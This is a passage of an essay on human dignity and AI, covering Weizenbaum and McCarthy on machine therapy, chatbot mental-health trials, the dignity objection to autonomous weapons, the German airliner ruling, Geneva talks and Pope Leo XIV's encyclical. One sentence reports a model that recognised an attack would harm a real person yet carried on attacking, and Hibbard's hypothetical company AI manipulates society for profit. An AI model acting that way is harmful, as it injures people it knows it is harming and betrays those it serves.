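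Weizenbaum's concern about responsibility would remain even if machines could understand people. In 1972 he warned that no human would any longer be responsible for "what the machine says", which would leave people with nobody to challenge. If a machine that understood families as well as any judge denied a father custody, the father could still reasonably want the decision to come from someone who lives under the same laws and has to answer for the verdict. According to The Independent's obituary, Weizenbaum doubted anyone could build a truly intelligent machine, but thought that even such a machine should not replace human decision-making.

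Weizenbaum's main objection to machine therapy also seems to survive in an altered form. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) feared that patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects. He compared them to the many surgeons who, after years of cutting and sewing bodies, see everyone as an object, including themselves. Surgeons understand people in the full sense, so a lack of understanding cannot be the whole problem. A human therapist who rushed patients through a checklist might do the same damage, and a machine that cared about its patients might avoid it. The comparison therefore supports an objection to a way of treating people that machines may make more common, rather than to machines as such.

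### "Vehement and vague"

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed the book in 1976 under the title "An Unreasonable Book". He called it moralistic and incoherent, and warned that moralising that is "both vehement and vague" invites authoritarian abuse. He saw nothing wrong with a computer therapist if it cured people. A draft of the review traced some of the book's politics to the new left. Weizenbaum retorted that "new left" was now used as "pinko" and "commie" had been not long before.

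McCarthy was right that disgust is a poor guide to what is wrong. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (McCarthy, 1976), he asked for a definition of obscenity, so that "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure not to commit it. He also asked whether a computer psychiatrist would still be immoral if its developers tested its benefits and side effects as doctors test other treatments. He thought such work premature until scientists understood the mind better, and he was not defending any existing program.

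By then Weizenbaum had named a harm, damage to patients' self-image. He pointed out that a lobotomy "cures" some mental disorders too, but does terrible harm. McCarthy preferred to say that a lobotomy cures nobody, because it destroys essential parts of the personality. So both men agreed that a treatment can relieve symptoms and still be a bad one. They disagreed about whether machine therapy would do hidden damage, and Weizenbaum offered an analogy with surgeons rather than evidence from patients.

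McCarthy also rejected the claim that a computer's different experience must prevent it from understanding people. He cited deaf-blind people, who develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. Their example shows that language and touch can make up for a great deal of missing experience. But deaf-blind people have human bodies, and other people fed and held them as infants, which is the part of human experience that Weizenbaum thought mattered most.

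### Dignity as a reason to build AI

Bill Hibbard, who had told Searle that a machine's consciousness is irrelevant to how dangerous it is, used the appeal to dignity to argue for AI in a book he first released in 2014. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) takes Weizenbaum to claim that computers will always lack human judgement and so should not make certain choices about people. Hibbard replies that human dignity requires people to "strive to remove our ignorance of the nature of existence". He believes they need AI for this, because human brains evolved to cope with their immediate surroundings and may be unable to imagine why the universe exists.

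Weizenbaum could accept all of this and still object to a computer therapist. An AI can help physicists without taking over anyone's work of caring for another person, and learning why the universe exists does not require automating psychotherapy. Hibbard also uses "dignity" to mean something people live up to by seeking knowledge, not the equal worth of every human being. That worth does not depend on curiosity, so a patient too depressed to wonder about the universe has as much of it as an astronomer.

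Hibbard himself thinks that the most intelligent minds will probably make the discoveries while ordinary people watch and enjoy "really great bread and circuses". If dignity requires striving, it is hard to see how most people could meet that requirement as spectators.

He shares more of Weizenbaum's worries than this dispute suggests. In 2015 he predicted that talking electronic companions would probably be available within 15 years, and that they would be very intrusive but so useful that few people would refuse them. He imagined a company called Omniscience that supplies everyone with a companion and instructs the AI behind them to maximise profits. The AI knows who influences whom and uses this to manipulate society.

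### When the treatment works

Modern chatbots are much harder to dismiss than ELIZA because they use what people tell them in situations no programmer wrote a rule for. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues at Dartmouth tested Therabot, a chatbot they had developed. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

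Among participants with depression, scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Users also rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients in other studies had rated theirs with a human therapist. The trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist. The researchers also monitored the conversations so they could step in, which many commercial services may not do.

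The fall in symptoms is harder for Weizenbaum to dismiss than patients' ratings of their bond with the chatbot, since his secretary might have rated ELIZA highly too. A depressed man who can get out of bed again is better off, even if he only imagined that the chatbot understood him. In 1976 Weizenbaum could not see how such a system could cure anyone in a reasonable sense of the word, and results like these make that position hard to maintain. They do not refute his prediction about self-image, because the trial did not test whether patients came to think of themselves as objects.

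Chatbot companionship may do harm that a short trial of therapy would miss. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, and to socialise less with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so the study also cannot show whether people would have been less lonely without one.

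Suppose a woman with depression faces a six-month wait for a therapist, and a well-tested chatbot would probably help her in the meantime. Weizenbaum would withhold the chatbot, partly because he thinks machine therapy would do too much harm to human culture. Withholding it would leave her ill to protect other people's idea of what a human being is, and a follower of Kant could object that this uses her as a means.

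The objection is much stronger if a clinic dismisses its therapists because chatbots are cheaper. Even if the patient's symptoms improve as much as they would have with a therapist, she has lost the chance to have another person listen to her, which she may want for its own sake. If wealthier patients can still pay for a human therapist, she may also reasonably conclude that the clinic thinks her less worthy of a person's time. Weizenbaum did not apply his rule for technologies with unforeseeable side effects to computer therapy, because he had already ruled such therapy out. But the rule would separate the two cases, since the chatbot meets a pressing need while she is on the waiting list, whereas the clinic's therapists were already meeting that need.

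## Autonomous weapons: the legal argument from dignity

Battlefield planning was one of the tasks Weizenbaum wanted to keep from computers. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued more narrowly that machines should not choose which people to kill. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) asked governments to suspend some of their work on *autonomous weapons*, which can select and attack targets on their own once someone switches them on.

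Heyns pointed out that an "autonomous" weapon needs only enough agency to find a target and fire, not free will or moral agency. Some weapons were already close to this in 2013. The American Phalanx gun detects missiles heading for a ship and shoots at them automatically, and the Israeli Harpy drone searches for radar transmitters and destroys them. Heyns worried most about machines that would pick out people.

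### Accuracy, responsibility and dignity

The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbid attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Heyns doubted that machines could follow these rules everywhere. A robot might not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, or might mistake a civilian carrying a large piece of metal for a fighter in plain clothes. These would be failures of understanding in the functional sense.

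But he also listed ways machines might do better than soldiers. They do not panic, take revenge or rape, and they can hold their fire until someone shoots at them. He noted an argument that if machines obeyed the laws of war better than people do, armies might have a duty to use them. The objection from accuracy also depends on where the weapon operates. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) contrasts a system that hunts individual fighters in a crowded city with one that protects a ship from enemy aircraft. The ship's system could stay within the law much more easily.

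A separate problem is that it can be hard to hold anyone responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. No court can punish the robot, and the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the politician who approved the weapon can all blame one another. A commander answers for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known about it in advance, and he may not understand the weapon's software well enough to foresee what it will do. Heyns thought that if nobody could be responsible for what a weapon did, its use should be unlawful. He also suggested remedies, such as assigning responsibility in advance and making the weapons record what they do.

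Heyns's remaining objection would apply even if engineers made the weapons accurate and lawyers settled who was responsible. He asked whether it might be "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill. He argued that a human should make that decision and bear the moral burden of each death, including an enemy soldier's. He called this consideration "overriding" because, if such killing is wrong in itself, no technical skill can justify it.

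In later work Heyns presented this as an argument about dignity. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reports Heyns's view that the machine's target becomes merely "an object that has to be destroyed", with no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. Heyns thought the weapons also injured the dignity of the people in whose name they killed, because those people lost the opportunity to make a moral decision. Writers for the campaign group Human Rights Watch similarly argue that a machine cannot respect the value of a life or comprehend its loss.

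The argument from dignity is about understanding in the full sense. A weapon might correctly identify every civilian and every raised white flag and still not grasp what anyone loses by dying. Such a weapon cannot insult anybody, so the complaint is against the army that uses it, for arranging a person's death without anybody considering whether that person should die.

Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) argues that in war the right to life is a right not to die arbitrarily, inhumanely or without anyone being accountable. A soldier can therefore have this right even though the laws of war allow his enemies to kill him at almost any time. The article also argues that dignity is more basic than the right to life. A murderer sentenced to death has lost his right to life in that country, but the guards still may not torture him.

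### The German airliner case

The best-known legal example of dignity as a constraint comes from German law on hijacked aircraft. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small plane, circled over the banks of Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed without hurting anyone. Germany had worried about such attacks since 11 September 2001, and its parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that took effect in January 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone was about to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop the attack.

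President Horst Köhler signed the act but urged the country's highest court to review it, according to DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006). Six people who often flew brought a complaint. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared section 14(3) void.

The judges began with two articles of the German constitution. Article 2(2) protects life but lets parliament limit that right by law, while Article 1(1) protects human dignity without any such exception. A law that permits killing must therefore still respect dignity, which generally forbids the state to turn a person into a "mere object". Hijackers have already treated the passengers as objects. The judges reasoned that the state does the same if the air force shoots the plane down, because it kills trapped, innocent passengers to save other people.

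Suppose a plane carrying 100 passengers is heading for a stadium with 5,000 people in it. The judges rejected the argument that shooting it down would save 5,000 lives and take almost nothing from passengers who will probably die within minutes anyway. They held that the constitution protects a life equally however little of it remains, and added that a minister relying on poor information could rarely be sure that the passengers were doomed. They called the idea that passengers consent to such a death by boarding a plane an "entirely preposterous fiction". They also refused to regard the passengers as part of the weapon.

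The state has a duty to protect the people in the stadium, but the judges held that it may use only means the constitution allows, and the constitution does not allow it to kill the passengers deliberately. This holds however many people are in the stadium, because the judges did not weigh the number of lives saved against the number lost.

They took a different view of a plane with only hijackers on board. Shooting it down would hold the hijackers responsible for what they had freely chosen to do, and they could save themselves at any moment by turning away. On this view, killing someone can be compatible with respecting his dignity. The act was invalid even for such planes, but only because parliament had no power to authorize this use of the armed forces.

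The claim that the state would use the passengers as a means is open to doubt. A surgeon who kills a healthy person for his organs needs that person, but the air force does not need the passengers. Shooting down the plane would save the stadium just as well if they were not on board. The judges had a stronger argument when they said that the state would be denying the passengers the protection it owes everyone. They limited their reasoning to operations outside a state of war. Without that limit, it might seem to forbid every attack in war that is likely to kill civilians. They did not decide whether someone who gave the order to shoot anyway would be guilty of a crime.

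The ruling therefore gives Heyns less support than it seems to. It shows that a court can treat dignity as an absolute limit, but the court objected to what a human minister might decide, and he understood what a life is worth. Heyns must also claim that a killing a soldier may lawfully carry out becomes wrong if a machine chooses the victim. The judges' remarks about hijackers are closer to his argument. The air force had to warn a plane before shooting, which gave the people in it a chance to respond, whereas a weapon that attacks a man because of his shape and body heat may give him no chance to do so.

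### Ten deaths or six

Suppose an army can choose between two weapons for a series of operations. Both would achieve the same military results and kill 40 enemy soldiers, but the human-operated weapon would kill 10 civilians and the autonomous one would kill 6. The four ways of judging this choice depend on different facts.

| Argument | What decides the matter | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Civilian deaths in these operations | Use the autonomous system, because four more civilians survive |
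| Wider consequences | Civilian deaths in all the operations that follow | It depends on how many more operations the army carries out |
| Responsibility | Whether a person can answer for each unlawful death | Use the autonomous system only if somebody can |
| Dignity as a constraint | Whether a person decided on each death | Reject the autonomous system |

Heyns warned that machines could reduce deaths in each conflict but increase the total, because governments go to war more readily when their own soldiers are safe. In this example, the advantage disappears once the army carries out two-thirds more operations. If it carries out twice as many, the autonomous system kills 12 civilians instead of 10.

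Someone who cares about responsibility might look at how the civilians died. If two of the ten deaths were crimes, a court could try the soldiers who committed them. If an unforeseeable software fault caused one of the six deaths, there might be no one to try. A government could solve much of this problem by making a named officer answerable for whatever the weapon does.

Treating dignity as a constraint rules out the autonomous system even if it kills no civilians, because it still selects 40 soldiers as targets. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First*, think campaigners should prefer the dignity argument for that reason. It troubles them that the argument from accuracy implies machines may attack soldiers freely as long as civilians are unharmed. But under the constraint, four civilians die who would have survived if the machine had been used.

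Requiring the human-operated system is hard to justify to the civilians themselves. If 10,000 of them live in the area, each has a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying with the human-operated system and a 6 in 10,000 chance with the autonomous one. Before the fighting starts, each therefore has a reason to prefer the autonomous system. The airline passengers were in a different position, because by the time the minister gave the order, shooting down the plane could only take away whatever chance of survival they had left. It is hard to see how a rule respects people if it makes them more likely to die, against their own wishes. The constraint is easier to defend by appealing to the 40 soldiers, who face the same risk under either system.

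Dignity might even count in favour of autonomous weapons. Koch notes in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics* that imprecise weapons have often left people to die slowly, in great pain and without medical care. Koch suggests that someone who cares about dignity might prefer autonomous weapons if they killed their victims immediately.

### Bombs, mines and thoughtless soldiers

Sharkey identifies the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher as the main critic of the argument from dignity. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, Birnbacher (2016) wants to limit the very open idea of dignity to a short list of individual rights, including the rights not to suffer severe humiliation and not to be treated merely as a means to other people's ends.

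He then asks whose rights an autonomous weapon would violate. He thinks civilians have a stronger claim than soldiers, who know what war involves and can sometimes refuse to fight. His argument is weaker for conscripts, who may face prison if they refuse. He accepts that living under unpredictable machines could cause enough dread to violate people's dignity. But he notes that remote-controlled drones can cause the same dread, and he denies that a machine's decision to kill is demeaning in itself.

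Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, admit that critics of these weapons have struggled to explain why it matters whether a soldier is killed by a person or a machine. They suggest that soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, so an army that sends a machine acts without their permission. This would explain why soldiers can accept the risks of war and still have grounds to object to autonomous weapons. But no soldier has made any such agreement, and soldiers who enlist once these weapons are common might reasonably seem to have accepted them too.

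A simpler objection is that bombs do not understand anything either. The usual reply is that a bomb does not choose its target. An officer who orders a bridge bombed has decided to attack whoever is on it, while one who releases an autonomous weapon knows only that it will attack anything in a certain area that fits a description. But artillery crews who shell a wood don't know exactly who is in it either, so the difference is one of degree.

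The difference can still be large. Suppose one officer sends a weapon against a column of tanks that he has been watching all morning, and another releases the same weapon over a province for a month. The first officer has made a decision about the people in those tanks, while the second has left nearly all of the decision to the machine, so Heyns's argument applies much more strongly to the second officer's use of the weapon. This suggests a rule about how much a person must know and decide before an attack, which might permit some uses of a weapon and forbid others.

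Landmines are a harder case, because a mine "selects" its victim by weight, whether that person is a soldier or a child. Heyns accepts the comparison and says the lack of a human decision was one reason for banning landmines. Another reason was that mines go on killing civilians for years after a war, which is an objection based on accuracy.

Comparisons like these lead Kahn, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, to complain that opponents cannot agree on a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has and that always violates dignity. The feature does not need to be unique to autonomous weapons, because if mines wrong people in the same way, that is a reason to object to both. But Kahn is right to ask whether it always violates dignity. A ship's gun that autonomously shoots down an unmanned missile kills nobody, so a ban on all autonomous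 weapons would need some other justification.

Critics also point out that soldiers often kill without reflecting. A frightened nineteen-year-old who fires at a movement in the dark has not weighed the worth of anyone's life. Heyns replies that people at least have the capacity for mercy. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell could not bring himself to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands, though the laws of war would have allowed it. Heyns feared that if armies built machines to meet the minimum standard for soldiers, nobody on the battlefield would be able to exceed it.

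People also fall below that standard, as Heyns admits, and a machine that never massacred prisoners could save many more lives than mercy like Orwell's does. The appeal to mercy is therefore weak as a prediction about how many people will survive. It is stronger as a claim about what one person owes another, since the man in the trench was in the sights of someone who could see him as a fellow human being. That person might still have shot him, but could then have been blamed for it.

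Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways but that other weapons do too, and she advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. The philosopher Robert Sparrow is more willing to base a ban on moral principle. In *Robots and respect*, he argues that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to justify a ban.

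### If a machine understood

The argument from dignity appeals to campaigners partly because better engineering does not seem to answer it. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology." She is right if better technology means better cameras and fewer errors. But if the objection is that machines do not understand what a life is worth, a machine that did understand would answer it.

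*Non-conscious on conscious violence* (Haiden, 2025) shows this dependence by describing the problem as violence by something without consciousness against someone who has it. On that description, the objection would not apply to a conscious weapon, at least if the weapon also knew what death means to people. Functional understanding would not be enough. When researchers asked Claude Mythos 5, it correctly answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it carried on attacking.

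Rosert and Sauer avoid the difficulty by holding that only humans should make life-and-death decisions, however capable machines become. They then need to explain why being human matters if understanding does not. Heyns offers one reason when he says that machines lack "morality and mortality". A machine might come to understand death without facing its own. Skerker and colleagues suggest another reason, that soldiers might have agreed to fight only other people. Both answers would still hold if machines came to understand more, but both are weaker than the complaint that nobody who understood what was happening chose the victim.

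There is also a practical reply. If Searle is right that a system can give perfect answers without understanding, no test of a weapon's behaviour could show that it had the understanding the objection demands. An army would also have an incentive to announce that its weapons had passed such a test. Lawmakers could therefore require a human decision for a long time without claiming that machines will never understand. And if a machine did know what it is to die, the army that ordered it to kill might be wronging the machine as well.

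### Dignity in European law

European law on AI already refers to dignity, though not to restrict weapons. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 7 requires each country that joins to adopt or maintain measures "to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" throughout the life of an AI system. According to the official commentary, AI should not dehumanise people or reduce them to data points, which is close to Heyns's complaint. But Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention.

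Under Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, human dignity "is inviolable" and "must be respected and protected". The wording is close to that of the German constitution. The charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law (Article 51), which limits its effect on how a national army chooses its weapons.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies the idea to particular systems. Article 5(1)(c) prohibits certain kinds of social scoring, in which an AI system rates people by their behaviour or character and the rating leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages for them. Recital 31, part of the act's statement of reasons, says that such systems may violate the right to dignity. Article 2(3) exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU rule closest to Heyns's principle, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation,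 does not mention dignity. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, such as the refusal of a loan.

In the *Omega* case of 2004, the EU's Court of Justice allowed the German city of Bonn to ban a laser-gun game that the authorities considered an affront to human dignity because players simulated killing one another. EU law is therefore uneven, since it can accept dignity as a reason to ban simulated killing, while the AI Act leaves actual killing by autonomous weapons to other laws.

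### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), 128 countries have ratified this treaty, and they decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026. The Red Cross and Pope Leo XIV also called for binding rules.

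A week-long conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without starting those negotiations, although a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text grew weaker on the last night. Supporters changed "protocol" to "instrument", hoping to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that countries would "negotiate" and that the instrument would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed.

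The countries agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without settling what it will contain or whether it will be binding. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but NPR also reports that the rules could be optional. The United States had proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines.

Activists told ABC News that armies had already used drones that can strike independently, though only in a few places. Countries that want binding rules sooner could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did when they banned landmines in 1997. Russia and the United States could stay out of it, as they did with the landmine treaty.

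## The encyclical Magnifica Humanitas: human dignity, and machines that "do not understand"

Pope Leo XIV's appeal for binding rules on autonomous weapons is part of a wider argument about AI in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), which he published six months before the Geneva conference. The encyclical begins with a choice between two building projects from the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel want to make a name for themselves. In the Book of Nehemiah, the people of Jerusalem rebuild their ruined city together, with each family repairing a stretch of the wall. Leo wants people to develop AI in the second way.

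*Magnifica Humanitas* is an *encyclical*, a letter through which a pope teaches the Catholic Church. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII defended factory workers in *Rerum Novarum*, and released it on 25 May. Like Searle, Leo XIV denies that computers understand anything in the full sense. Searle inferred that the machines themselves are no threat, but Leo XIV thinks people should be very careful about what they entrust to machines.

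### From equal dignity to a slower pace

Leo XIV devotes most of the first 96 paragraphs to the Church's social teaching. In chapter two he gives the religious account of dignity, based on the belief that people are made in the image of God. He also restates several principles there, two of which matter for AI. *Subsidiarity* means that decisions belong with the smallest group able to make them well, so a government minister should not set the timetable of a village school. The *universal destination of goods* means that God intended the world's resources for everyone, so owners have duties to people who lack them.

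*Magnifica Humanitas* turns to AI in paragraph 97, and in paragraph 98 it describes today's systems as more "cultivated" than "built". A bridge engineer specifies every beam, whereas AI developers set up the conditions in which a model forms its own internal connections, and they only partly understand the result. This is a fair description, and interpretability researchers would agree with it.

In paragraph 99 Leo denies that AI understands, and in paragraph 104 he argues that it is not morally neutral. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to a woman of forty because she was convicted of theft at nineteen. The software has no opinion of her, but somebody decided that an old conviction should count, or let the software learn from records in which it did. Leo complains that systems like this know nothing of compassion, mercy or forgiveness, or of the hope that people can change.

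A secular critic could answer that statutes cannot understand mercy either, and that strict rules often protect the poor. Some American universities stopped requiring the SAT, a standardised admissions test, partly for the sake of equality. Critics of that change argue that poor applicants had better chances with the test than with admissions officers who judge the whole person, because officers tend to favour the polish that money buys. This argument is a good reply to the claim that human discretion is always kinder, but it does not make the test neutral, because the people who choose a strict rule are responsible for its effects.

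In the paragraphs that follow, Leo asks for clear accountability and a slower pace, so that the communities AI affects have time to take part and ask questions. Accountability is hard if paragraph 98 is right, because the bank may be unable to tell the woman why its model refused her loan. It could still tell her who chose the model, how they tested it and which employee can overrule it. Those facts would be enough for her to challenge the decision.

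Leo's critics are right that a slower pace also does harm. If a program reads X-rays well and a district has no radiologist, tumours will be missed during a year of consultation. The "communities" consulted may in practice be whichever organised groups are best at blocking things. Leo's case is strongest where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as when a court has already dismissed the staff who knew how to work without the software.

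Leo objects in paragraph 107 that alignment, which AI companies usually describe as their main safety problem, is not enough if only a few people decide which values the model should have. If a company's model did exactly what the company's ten directors thought right in every school, hospital and court, it would be perfectly aligned, but everyone else would live under the directors' values. Kulveit and colleagues feared that humans would lose their influence without anybody taking it from them, but in this case the directors would gain the influence that other people lose.

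In paragraph 110, Leo XIV calls for "disarming" AI. He means more than weapons, since he also wants an international agreement to restrain the technological arms race. In chapter five, under the heading "Weapons and artificial intelligence", he asks that a human being remain in control of decisions to kill, that armies record how they reach each decision, and that a particular person always be responsible.

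These demands follow as much from Heyns's argument from responsibility as from his argument from dignity, since a court would need such a record. They are also easy to satisfy formally. An officer who approves 80 targets an hour from a list has 45 seconds for each. His name would be in the record, but he would hardly have considered whether each person should die.

### What machines do not know "from within"

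In paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo writes that artificial intelligences have no experiences or body and feel no joy or pain. They do not know "from within" what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. They have no conscience, because they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. They may imitate language and analytical skill, and even simulate empathy, but "they do not understand what they produce".

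This claim is about understanding in the full sense. Leo does not deny functional understanding, so a model that refutes a famous conjecture is not a counterexample. He also does not predict what machines will be unable to do, so advances in AI do not make paragraph 99 outdated, as they did Floridi's remarks about toasters. For the same reason, the paragraph does not imply that AI will remain weak.

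*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 under Pope Francis, gives the reasoning behind the denial at greater length. It points out that computer scientists define intelligence by what a system does. McCarthy, for example, described the problem of AI as making a machine behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human being. The note calls this definition reductive because it leaves out how the machine arrives at its answers, and concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but does not have "the ability to think".

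The note follows the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished two ways the mind works. *Ratio* is reasoning step by step towards a conclusion. *Intellectus* is the inward grasp of a truth, and reasoning depends on it because the first step has to start from something the reasoner sees directly. A schoolgirl uses *ratio* when she follows each line of the proof that there is no largest prime number, and *intellectus* when she sees why there couldn't be one. On this account, a machine might produce every line of the proof without grasping any of it.

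The Vatican adds that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, body and soul, and grows through experience and relationships. People can learn from an illness, from making up after a quarrel or from a sunset. Weizenbaum gave similar reasons for keeping computers out of the courtroom, though he did not base them on the soul.

Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a theological reading of the encyclical, says that in the note's view, intelligence in the fullest sense implies conscience, responsibility and soul. If intelligence requires a soul, better performance could never make a machine intelligent in this sense. Catholic Outlook sees the encyclical's scope and authority as its main advance. Vatican departments had already laid the ethical groundwork, and a pope has now made AI part of the Church's social teaching.

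This reasoning supports some parts of paragraph 99 better than others. A system that has never had a friend, or anything to lose, probably does not know from within what friendship is, but that is a poor reason to deny that it feels pain. A dog has no idea what responsibility means, yet it feels pain when someone treads on its paw. The dog does have a living body, and perhaps only living bodies can feel, but theories of consciousness disagree about that.

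Paragraph 99 is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 98. If developers understand their own systems so poorly, it is unclear how Leo can be sure that the systems have no experiences. His best answer would be that his conclusion rests on an account of what a person is, and anyone who accepts that account does not need to inspect the systems. Everyone else has reason to treat his denial that AI feels joy or pain as a reasonable opinion on an open question.

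### Olah at the Vatican

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research on the internal structure of models, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026), he agrees with Leo that AI remains mysterious even to the people who train it. He says people understand an aeroplane because they designed every part of it, whereas AI models are "grown" from an enormous inheritance of human thought and speech.

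He then reports that his team keeps finding things in the models that are "mysterious, even unsettling". These include structures that resemble findings from neuroscience, evidence of introspection, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He says he does not know what this means, but thinks it "warrants ongoing discernment".

Olah's remarks don't flatly contradict paragraph 99, although some commentators thought they did. Olah was describing what the states do, while Leo was denying that anyone feels them. A state that mirrors fear might make a model abandon a task or warn its user, as fear might a person, without the model feeling afraid. The two still disagree about whether models could feel such states, which Leo rules out and Olah leaves open.

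Olah's findings are weaker evidence of feeling than they sound. A model has to represent grief to continue a widow's letter convincingly, so researchers should expect to find such a state whether or not the model feels anything. Olah compares making a model to bringing a fictional character to life. A novelist can work out in detail what a grieving character would do next, and nobody thinks the character is really grieving. The comparison is imperfect, because the novelist can draw on her own feelings, and nobody knows whether the model has anything equivalent.

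Olah's most useful contribution to the encyclical's argument was about AI companies rather than machine minds. He began by admitting that every leading AI company, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed the need to make money, the race to stay at the front of research, geopolitics, pride and ambition, and he asked for critics whom those pressures cannot sway. Leo worries in paragraph 107 that a few people will decide the values of AI, and Olah, who is one of those few, agreed that they need to be watched.

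Olah also raised a problem for the universal destination of goods. If AI replaces human labour on a very large scale, a handful of wealthy countries will hold most of the gains, and he said no mechanism exists for sharing them globally. The United States could tax an American AI company to support an American lorry driver who lost his job, but a call-centre worker in Manila who lost hers to the same company's software would have no claim on that money.

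### If paragraph 99 were false

If researchers somehow established that a model has experiences, fully understands what it writes and has a conscience, much of the encyclical would still hold. The ten directors would still have too much power, the woman at the bank would still need someone who could reconsider her case, and the worker in Manila would still need an income. Leo's arguments in all these cases concern how people treat one another through machines.

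Human beings would also keep their equal dignity, because Leo never based it on superior intelligence. The Vatican warns that treating human and machine intelligence as equivalent encourages people to value one another by the work they can do. It insists that an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old person have full dignity.

Paragraph 99's claim that machines do not understand is not enough to show that they have no dignity, because an unconscious patient understands nothing at the moment and her dignity is intact. Catholics can reply that the patient belongs to a kind of being whose nature is to understand, even when she cannot exercise the ability. But then her dignity rests on her human nature, and a machine would be excluded for not being human even if it understood perfectly well.

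The Vatican holds that only human beings are moral agents, and it quotes Francis's remark that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, whereas people "in their hearts are capable of deciding". If a machine could decide in that way, responsibility would change only in part. The machine might share the blame for a wrongful death, as a soldier shares it when he carries out a criminal order, but the officer who gave the order would be no less guilty. Leo's demand that a person answer for every decision to kill would therefore still apply, even if one could no longer object that the machine cannot grasp what a death means.

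The Church's teaching on artificial companions depends much more heavily on its denial that machines understand. The Vatican accepts that AI may help people form genuine connections with one another, but says that AI itself can only simulate a relationship. On this view, a lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening is mistaking a simulation for a friend. If the chatbot understood him and cared what happened to him, it would be a friend, though talking to it every evening might still mean neglecting his children.

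If Leo XIV is wrong in paragraph 99, the first claim he would have to drop is that AI is a tool, as he calls it in the chapter three heading "A valuable tool that requires vigilance". A company may copy a tool, sell it, run it all night and delete it. It could hardly be right to do all this to a being that felt pain and had a conscience. Leo's mistake would therefore mostly harm the machines, while people would still have nearly all the protections he asks for.

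### Limits that are not defects

In paragraphs 115 to 122 Leo argues against treating human beings as something to be surpassed. He opposes *transhumanism*, the project of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, and a form of *posthumanism* that looks forward to beings that are no longer human. He argues that being finite does not diminish people, that frailty and dependence are part of human life, and that a society that regards them as faults will come to despise its frailest and most dependent members. He also contrasts engineered improvement with what he calls the authentic "more than human", which comes through grace, the free gift of God.

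Critics found this objection strange coming from a pope, who promises believers eternal life. Leo can reply that God offers that life to everyone, regardless of talent or wealth, while a company would sell its improvements to people who could pay. That reply would not work against a government that gave everyone the same improvements for free. His objection would then depend on religious beliefs about the purpose of human life.

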